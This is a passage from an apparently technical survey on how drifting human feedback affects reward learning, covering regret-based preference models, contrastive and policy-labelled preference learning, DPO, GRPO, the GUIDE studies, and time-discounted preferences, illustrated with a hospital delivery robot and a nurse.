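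Judging by optimal behaviour would make the nurse consistent but could lead to a bad result. If she prefers the pharmacy because a perfect robot would go round the ward, and this robot never learns to, it will speed past the patients as a result of her choice. The pharmacy is the better errand only if the robot will go round on more than 5/9 of its trips (about 56%), assuming it speeds on the rest. Dandekar and colleagues make the same point with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one, where the short road is better only if the car will drive well.

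Their ideal rater holds the beliefs that lead training to produce the best policy it can from the available comparisons. In their simulations, raters who assumed a perfect agent often did worse than this ideal. A real rater, such as a nurse, could only approximate the ideal because she would have to know in advance how well training will go.

### Learning the policy without a reward model

If people do judge by regret, the learner can skip the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a version of reinforcement learning that pays the learner a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. With α as the size of the bonus, the best policy and the optimal advantage then determine each other:

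A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

Putting this into the regret model removes the advantage and leaves only the policy:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic( Σ_{σ₁} γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t) − Σ_{σ₂} γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t) )

The learner adjusts π until this formula fits people's choices, without having to estimate a value or add up rewards over time. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy given unlimited data from raters who follow the regret model.

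At the ward, with α = 1, comparisons that reflect the values 0, 6 and 10 would train the robot to take the detour on 98.2% of trips, drive slowly on 1.8% and speed on less than 0.01%. This policy also preserves the order of the two worse routes. If building work closed the detour, the robot would drive slowly about 400 times as often as it would speed, whereas the COACH-trained robot in the previous section was equally likely to do either.

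The method can use clips from any source, including old ones, because it assumes that every comparison refers to the same optimal policy. A rater who judges by the learner's present abilities breaks that assumption. Comparisons of the two errands made before the robot learned to go round would contradict those made after, and equal numbers of each would leave the robot with no preference between the errands.

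Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning mainly on simulated robot-arm tasks, where a computer program chose between clips by regret. With many comparisons per clip, it beat methods based on reinforcement learning on five of six tasks. It also learned from sets of 100 or 500 human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots, with mixed results. It scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 89 for the better of two methods that learn a reward model first, but only 48 against 77 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that regret describes the walking choices poorly, since a single person made them by following rules planned in advance.

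### Recording which policy made each clip

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that contrastive preference learning treats every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it. A bad outcome may then look like bad luck when the real cause was a bad policy. Their remedy is to store with each clip the policy that made it, and to use

quality of a step = Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s)

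where π is the stored policy. Contrastive preference learning has Q\* in place of Q^π. In terms of the policy being learned, the new quantity is α log π\*(a|s) minus a penalty for how far π will depart from π\* on later steps. The penalty explains why a good first step led to little.

The labels resolve the contradiction in the errands example. A pharmacy clip from the robot's first week has a Q of 0 because the robot went on to speed through the ward, while one from the trained robot has a Q of 9. The nurse can rank the laboratory above the first clip and below the second without changing her mind.

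Cho and colleagues tested the method on the same six robot-arm tasks, again with computer-generated choices. One dataset came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The other mixed clips from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. Averaging their published success rates over the six tasks gives:

| Clips | Comparisons | Reward model first | Contrastive preference learning | With policy labels |
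|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies | Many per clip | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies | One per clip | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies | Many per clip | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies | One per clip | 58% | 40% | 66% |

The labelled method's lead over contrastive preference learning grows from 17 to 23 points, and from 21 to 26, when the clips come from policies of different quality, as one would expect if the labels help separate the policy's mistakes from chance. The labelled method beat the reward-model method less consistently, winning on only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. Contrastive preference learning also did much worse here than in Hejna and colleagues' own tests, perhaps because Cho and colleagues generated noisier choices.

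When the true policy is unknown, Cho and colleagues substitute a made-up policy that always takes the actions seen in the clip. This made results only slightly worse when the clips came from similar policies, but considerably worse when they came from a mix of policies.

A label recording which policy produced a clip is nearly enough for a learner to interpret policy-dependent feedback, but a moving baseline depends on the policy the rater had in mind. The two policies are the same if she rates a learner's recent clips and knows its habits well. They differ if she rates a clip from the robot's first week after months with the trained robot. The learner would then need a second label for the policy she was used to when she gave the rating, much as it did when inferring a reward from scores.

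### Training people to use a fixed standard

Another approach is to try to change how people judge, rather than change the algorithm to suit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They steered some participants toward judging by partial return and others toward judging by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

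The most artificial method displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number. Their choices shifted significantly towards whichever quantity was shown. This shows that people can be steered, but the method requires the true reward function, which nobody has in a real application.

Teaching people to calculate the quantity themselves also worked in a test with ten people per group. The regret-trained group's choices produced good reward functions more often than the control group's. The group trained on partial return also followed its model more closely, but its choices led to comparatively poor reward functions.

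To test whether the training transferred, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught another group of people on the delivery game and tested them on a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Partial-return training carried over, but regret training did not. They suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out and the participants trained on it reported more trouble concentrating. The third method, simply rewording the question, had significant effects only for some combinations of wording and task.

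Regret training is attractive for the hospital because it would give the nurse a standard that does not change as the robot's behavior changes. The transfer result is discouraging, because she would have to apply that standard in wards where nobody can tell her the right answer. The study also did not include a learner that improved over time, so it is unknown whether training can stop people from grading on progress.

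Raters may depart from such instructions for their own reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a machine. Sometimes people overrode their own judgement to instil a norm, which is closer to teaching than to measurement.

### Two answers to one prompt

In language-model training, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Raters commonly see two answers to the same prompt. If a rater subtracts a baseline b that reflects what she has come to expect of the model, it drops out of the comparison:

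[ Q(answer 1) − b ] − [ Q(answer 2) − b ] = Q(answer 1) − Q(answer 2)

It stays in a score or a thumbs-up. Take two answers worth 6 and 10 (invented numbers), and a rater who first works with a weak model and later with a strong one:

| What the rater is used to | Score for answer 1 | Score for answer 2 | Thumbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (b = 2) | +4 | +8 | Up, up | 4 |
| Strong model (b = 9) | −3 | +1 | Down, up | 4 |

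The thumbs rating for answer 1 flips even though the answer has not changed. Answer 2 wins the comparison by the same margin both times, so a developer could pool comparisons from different months more safely than thumbs ratings.

The baseline cancels only if it is the same for both answers. It doesn't cancel if the rater knows which model wrote which answer and expects more from one model. It also doesn't cancel if she compares answers to different prompts, since she may expect a better answer to an easy question than to a hard one.

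The problem in the errands example also arises in longer conversations. Suppose one answer asks the user a clarifying question and the other guesses what the user wants. Asking is better if the model will make good use of the reply; otherwise it wastes time. A rater's preference may therefore change as the model improves, even though both answers respond to the same prompt.

Comparisons also lose information. Adding the same number to a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt does not change how those answers compare, so comparing them cannot show whether any of them is acceptable. If two answers both breach a norm, one still wins. A thumbs-down for both would have revealed the breach, provided the rater was judging by the norm rather than by what she was used to.

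Knox and colleagues apply their regret account to the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons, then train the language model as if each reply ended the conversation, which sets the discount factor to 0. This is odd for a system built for dialogue, but it makes sense if the reward model has actually learned the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage already includes later consequences, so the highest-scoring reply is the best one. The code would be the same under either interpretation.

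This interpretation is appealing, but it depends on raters judging each reply as if the rest of the conversation would go perfectly. If they instead imagine the conversation continuing with the model they know, the reward model learns an advantage for that model's policy, which training then changes. The human evidence for regret that Knox and colleagues rely on comes from the delivery game, in which people compared routes rather than replies.

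*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used way to train language models from comparisons without a separate reward model, has a similar link to regret. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning, in which each clip is one step long and both clips start in the same situation. The baseline cancels because both clips share that start.

How much language-model raters use a moving baseline is a separate question from what effects it would have. Dandekar and colleagues changed what people believed about an agent rather than tracking scores while a model improved. A direct test would mix the same old answers into raters' work as the models improved, and collect both scores and comparisons. If only the baseline moved, scores for the old answers would fall while the comparisons between them stayed the same. If the raters' taste had changed, the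 comparisons would probably change too.

### The advantage that the algorithm calculates

Papers on language-model training use the word "advantage" constantly, but they usually mean something that the algorithm calculates from a reward it has already received. No person supplies it. A common example is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The algorithm has the model write several answers to one prompt, obtains a reward r_i for each from a reward model or an automatic checker, and calculates

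A_i = ( r_i − average reward of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in four is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73. Once the model gets three in four right, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58, and when all four are right, each has an advantage of 0.

The advantages for correct answers shrink as the model improves, much as the nurse's praise for going round does, but the reward for a correct answer is always 1. The algorithm can measure the model's current performance directly. It recalculates the baseline for every group and does not store the advantage as a fact about the answer. When a nurse scores by improvement, the learner receives only the score after she has subtracted her baseline, and has to guess what that baseline was.

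The two kinds of advantage can occur in the same system. If a person scored every answer in a group herself, against one baseline b, the algorithm would remove it along with the group average:

( r_i − b ) − ( average − b ) = r_i − average

If one person scored all the answers in a group at the same time, her shifting standard would not distort comparisons within that group. In practice, the scores usually come from a reward model trained beforehand on many people's judgements. If that model learned from raw scores given at different times, its scores for two answers in the same group may reflect different past standards, and subtracting the group's average cannot remove both.

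## Keeping up with feedback that drifts

The reason the nurse's scores have changed determines whether the hospital robot should keep, correct or discard her old ones. A moving baseline is only one possible reason.

### Five reasons why scores change

Most of the reasons fit into one formula:

score = k [ q(a) − b ] + noise

Here q(a) is the long-run value the nurse sees in route a, b is her baseline, and k is the number of slider points she gives per point of value.

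If the nurse's baseline moves, b changes. If she starts to save the ends of the slider for extreme cases, k falls. If she changes her mind about the norm itself, q changes. When she is tired, she gives fewer scores, and they are noisier because she takes less care.

The fifth reason is that a robot with a new policy reaches new situations, so the nurse scores different actions, even though she scores any given action the same as before. Suppose she gives every laboratory trip 8 and every ward trip 2. A robot that makes 90% of its trips to the laboratory averages 7.4, and one that makes half its trips there averages 5.

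Real teachers change in several of these ways at once. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists concept drift alongside varying accuracy, availability, bias and delay, and notes that this mixture makes it hard to isolate the effect of any teaching method. Many researchers therefore use simulated teachers, which drift only if the researchers program them to.

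### Showing the teacher an old clip again

Old recordings can separate the causes. Suppose the nurse scored recordings of the three routes −0.8, +5.2 and +9.2 in the first weeks. She now scores them again, mixed with recent recordings and without dates. If only one thing has changed, the new scores would be:

| What has changed | Speeding | Driving slowly | Going round | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
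| Her baseline, from 0.8 to 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 | All fall by 8.5 |
| Her use of the slider, with k halved | −0.4 | +2.6 | +4.6 | All halve |
| Her view of slow driving, now worth 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +9.2 | One moves alone |
| Her energy | Often 0 | Often 0 | Often 0 | Scores recover after a rest |
| Only the situations the robot meets | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 | None moves |

(She might think less of slow driving if patients complained that a slow robot disturbs them for longer.)

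One recording can only show that something has changed. With two, a change in baseline and a change in how the person uses the slider can together explain almost any pair of scores, so a third is needed to check that explanation.

The dates matter because a nurse who knows that a clip is old may judge it as a good effort for a beginner, which would hide the moving baseline. An experimenter could test this by showing the same clip to two groups of nurses, labelled "first week" for one and "today" for the other. Fatigue and changes of mind could not explain a difference between the groups. But a nurse might also give a clip extra credit just because she thinks it is recent, since Solomon and colleagues' participants tended to assume that updates had helped.

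*CREW* (2024), which presents a platform for research on human–AI teams, reports a study in which 50 people worked for about 40 minutes without a break. They spent ten minutes on cognitive tests and the rest training agents to play games. If the scores they gave the agents fell during training, the cause could be fatigue, better agents or both. To test for fatigue, the experimenter can ask people to score the same clip at the start and end of a session, and again after a break.

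### GUIDE: a model that takes over from the trainer

The best human data on drifting scores come from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 adults without special training taught agents three games. In Bowling, the agent aims and steers a ball. In Find Treasure, it searches a maze that it can only partly see, and in Hide-and-Seek it chases an opponent through a maze. The trainer moves a mouse over a window to give a continuous score from −1 to +1. The agent adds this score to the game's own reward and maximises the sum.

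In GUIDE, a neural network learns to predict the trainer's scores while she gives them, then replaces her when she leaves. This method assumes that the same action in the same situation always gets the same score, although GUIDE says that people's criteria often change during training.

With ten minutes of human feedback, GUIDE agents reached a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without a trainer. GUIDE adds up people's scores like rewards, which can let an agent earn praise by repeating a loop. The maze games offer some protection against this because each step subtracts 1 point and success adds 10. Even constant full praise only cancels the step penalty, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. The game's reward also gives the agent a fixed goal if a trainer's baseline moves.

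### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores given close together

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the scores that GUIDE's 50 trainers gave to build a better replacement for the human trainer when that person is absent. Their method assumes that a person's standard hardly changes within five seconds.

Each data point is a short clip of three images with the agent's actions and the trainer's score. The method takes a window of ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, 45 in all. The clip with the higher score wins. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the comparison counts as a tie, so that the model does not learn from tiny movements of the mouse. A reward model then learns from the comparisons using the usual logistic formula.

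Ten minutes of training produce about 1,200 clips. If the window moves forward one clip at a time, it yields about 10,800 different comparisons, or 1.5% of all possible pairs. The method leaves out the other pairs because their scores come from different times.

This version, called Pref-GUIDE Individual, trains a separate reward model for each person. A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, uses all 50 models to compare each pair of clips and averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1, which also reflects how much the models agree. It then trains a new reward model on these labels.

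After the human phase, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests:

| Method | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Best overall | Best overall |

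In both maze games, Voting outperformed even a detailed reward function written by experts. Performance fell noticeably when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the ties from the Individual version. This supports the idea that scores given far apart in time are hard to compare, but it does not establish why, because a short window reduces the effect of every slow change in the trainer.

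Voting reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but it cannot remove drift that all the trainers share. If all 50 raise their standards as their agents improve, the average rises too, and only the short windows protect against that.

The windows have limits too. A trainer may expect more in an open corridor than in a difficult corner, so her baseline can differ even between neighbouring clips. A window also needs some variety in behaviour. If the hospital robot goes round the ward on 90% of trips and drives slowly on 5%, a window of ten trips has about a 40% chance of including a slow one. If it always goes round, every comparison is a tie and the robot learns nothing new. However, ties do not lower the value it assigns to going round, whereas shrinking scores do in TAMER.

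### Was the inconsistency really a moving baseline?

To look for inconsistency in the scores, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar clips near each other on a map, then coloured each clip by its score. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, especially in the maze games. They also picked eight clips per game from one trainer and found the closest match to each from at least 100 time steps away. The matched images were nearly identical but had very different scores.

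Their explanation sounds much like policy-dependent feedback. They suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later penalise the same behaviour because by then they expect the agent to head for the goal. If so, some of the feedback they call inconsistent carries information about how the trainer's expectations changed.

The matching clips do not prove this. A three-image clip leaves out much of what the trainer saw, such as whether the agent had just spent ten seconds going in circles. GUIDE corrects for reaction time by shifting everyone's scores by the same amount, one second in the maze games, so a slower trainer's scores may end up on the wrong clips. Some trainers may have stopped paying attention and left the mouse where it was.

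The existing data could help answer the question. GUIDE tested the maze agents every two minutes, so researchers know roughly how good each agent was when it received a score. If trainers' baselines moved, they should score the later of two matching clips lower when the agent had improved in between, and higher when it had got worse. Random noise would favour neither direction, and fatigue would not make trainers more generous after a decline. Ji and Chen did not report such a test.

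Numerical scores may be worth collecting even if they drift. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared them with good-or-bad labels from crowdworkers and concluded that scores can help learning if the learner handles them properly.

### Asking for old actions to be scored again

Rescoring a few old recordings can put old and new scores on the same scale. Suppose the nurse's scores for recordings of slow driving and going round have both fallen by 8.5. The gap between them is the same, so her use of the slider has not changed, but her baseline has risen. The robot can add 8.5 to today's ward scores and combine them with the old ones. Exam boards do something similar when they repeat questions to compare results from different years. A third recording can help show whether she has changed her mind about one of the first two.

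The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows people earlier clips with the scores they gave and lets them revise those scores. This encourages a consistent scale, but it would spoil a test for drift because people could copy their old answers. In experiments with a scripted teacher, the method matched or beat PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons, even though PEBBLE received over three times as much feedback. But a scripted teacher has no reason to revise old scores, so these experiments do not measure how much rescoring helps when people give the scores.

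Estimating a separate baseline for each stage of training, as described earlier, avoids rescoring if the baseline stays constant within each stage. But this method fails once the robot always goes round.

### Letting the policy change slowly

Another remedy is to keep the policy nearly fixed until the feedback model is up to date. This gives the nurse time to get used to the robot's current habits and the robot time to collect new scores for every route. The robot's estimates then all refer to the same baseline, and it can safely change its policy a little.

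This is slow, because a robot that tries each of its two less common routes on 5% of trips needs about 200 trips to get ten new scores for each. The nurse can still get tired or change her mind during those trips, and the wait itself may make her scores drift. In the virtual-dog experiment, people gave negative scores to a dog whose behavior hadn't changed, perhaps because they were disappointed.

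There is no general rule for how slowly rewards must adapt to keep the learner stable, and Bahrpeyma calls the relationship between adaptation speed and stability unresolved. One precaution, which his review notes in one recent method, is to recalculate the rewards of stored experiences whenever the reward model changes. Otherwise, the learner continues to train on rewards from the previous model.

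### CueLearner: saying how to change an action

A teacher can also avoid scores altogether and say how an action should change, for example "more to the left". In Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, a neural network φ learns to predict such corrections from the situation and the action. The robot starts with the action its policy suggests, then corrects it repeatedly:

new action = old action + φ(situation, old action)

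It stops when the correction becomes very small or after a maximum number of steps. Each correction can lead to actions the teacher has never judged, where the network's errors may build up. The researchers therefore collect new feedback on the corrected actions and retrain the network after each round.

This feedback is relative to the action, not to the robot's usual behaviour. If the robot passes half a metre from a bed and the nurse wants two metres, "further away" is the right correction whatever the robot did last week. The correction therefore stays useful after the policy changes. It could still become outdated if the best action depended on what the robot would do next, as with the two errands.

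The method used feedback efficiently in simulation. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third, and the same reduction took five times as many good-or-bad labels. A four-legged robot learned to navigate with 350 to 500 corrections but needed almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. About 500 corrections also taught a trained robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time, up from 48%, without lowering its success rate.

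Corrections worked less well when the new environment was very different from the old one. When large changes to the robot's actions were allowed, its success rate fell from 68% to 61%.

Computer programs supplied the corrections in these tests, but for a final test on a real robot, Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing between clockwise, counterclockwise and "already optimal". The last option is useful for norms because it lets the teacher confirm good behaviour instead of falling silent. However, nobody has tested whether ordinary teachers would keep choosing it once good behaviour became routine.

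### Why developers retrain reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with new outputs. A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards, including unfamiliar kinds of answer that the reward model may score inaccurately.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores a familiar answer at 8. It also scores 100 unfamiliar answers, each worth 5, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of those 100 scores will be about 10 on average, so training will favour an answer worth 5 over one worth 8. Developers can use comparisons on fresh outputs to detect the mistake and retrain the reward model.

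This problem would arise even if raters never changed their standards, so the need for retraining does not show that human preferences have drifted. But the raters may change as well. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review describes repeated rounds of RLHF as updating the reward model from preferences that depend on the policy. Ji and Chen warn that training can become unstable when the policy and reward model change together, because both the behaviour and its target keep moving. Neither work measures how much of the need for retraining comes from new outputs and how much from changing standards.

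The test suggested earlier, which mixes old answers into raters' work, could separate the two causes. If raters still make the same choices on old pairs but the reward model fails on new ones, unfamiliar outputs are the likely cause.

Old comparisons are worth keeping in that case. Suppose a language model has learned not to insult users. Its fresh outputs contain no insults, so a reward model trained only on those outputs has no examples showing that insults are bad, and later training could bring them back.

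### Giving old preferences less weight

Sometimes people really do change their minds, and the learner should follow. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO by giving old comparisons less weight:

loss = −Σ w^age × log P(the answer the person chose)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.95, a comparison loses half its influence after about 14 time steps. A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which discards everything older than a certain age. In a small synthetic test, the two methods reached similar accuracy, but gradual discounting needed fewer training steps.

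Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the method's shortfall, assuming a known limit on how much preferences can change. For a given limit, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many that standard methods need.

The researchers tested the method on a version of the Llama 2 language model, with simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the labels gradually moved from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored time. In tests with sudden changes, it led by as much as 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most labels. It did as well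 as ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results show that discounting works when recent labels cover the same questions as old ones. The theory requires a minimum number of labels in every period, but teachers may stop commenting on some norms.

### When the teacher stops mentioning a norm

Suppose the nurse has told the hospital robot 20 times that going round is better than driving slowly. The robot either counts all her comparisons equally or reduces the weight of each by 5% a week. The table covers two cases. In the first, she changes her mind and gives one opposite comparison a week. In the second, the robot always goes round, so she says nothing for 60 weeks, and then a hurried doctor says once that driving slowly was better.

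| What happened | Equal weights | 5% less weight each week |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse changed her mind | Robot switches after 21 weeks | Robot switches after 14 weeks |
| The robot mastered the norm, then heard one opposite opinion | 20 to 1 for going round | 0.92 to 1 against going round |

Forgetting old feedback helps the robot adapt when people change their minds, but it also lets one careless comment overturn a norm that nobody has withdrawn. If the nurse says nothing more about her old instructions, the robot treats them as if they no longer matter.

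A better rule would reduce the weight of an old comparison only when someone judges the same choice again. The robot would still need 14 opposite comparisons to follow the nurse's change of mind, but 60 weeks without feedback would leave the weights unchanged. After the doctor's comment, the evidence would still favour going round by 19 to 1.

This rule cannot detect a change of mind that nobody mentions, so the robot should occasionally ask. For example, the nurse could compare old recordings of a slow trip and a detour every four weeks. Even with weekly discounting, her repeated answers would keep the norm's weight above that of four fresh comparisons. The robot would not have to drive past the patients to get these answers.
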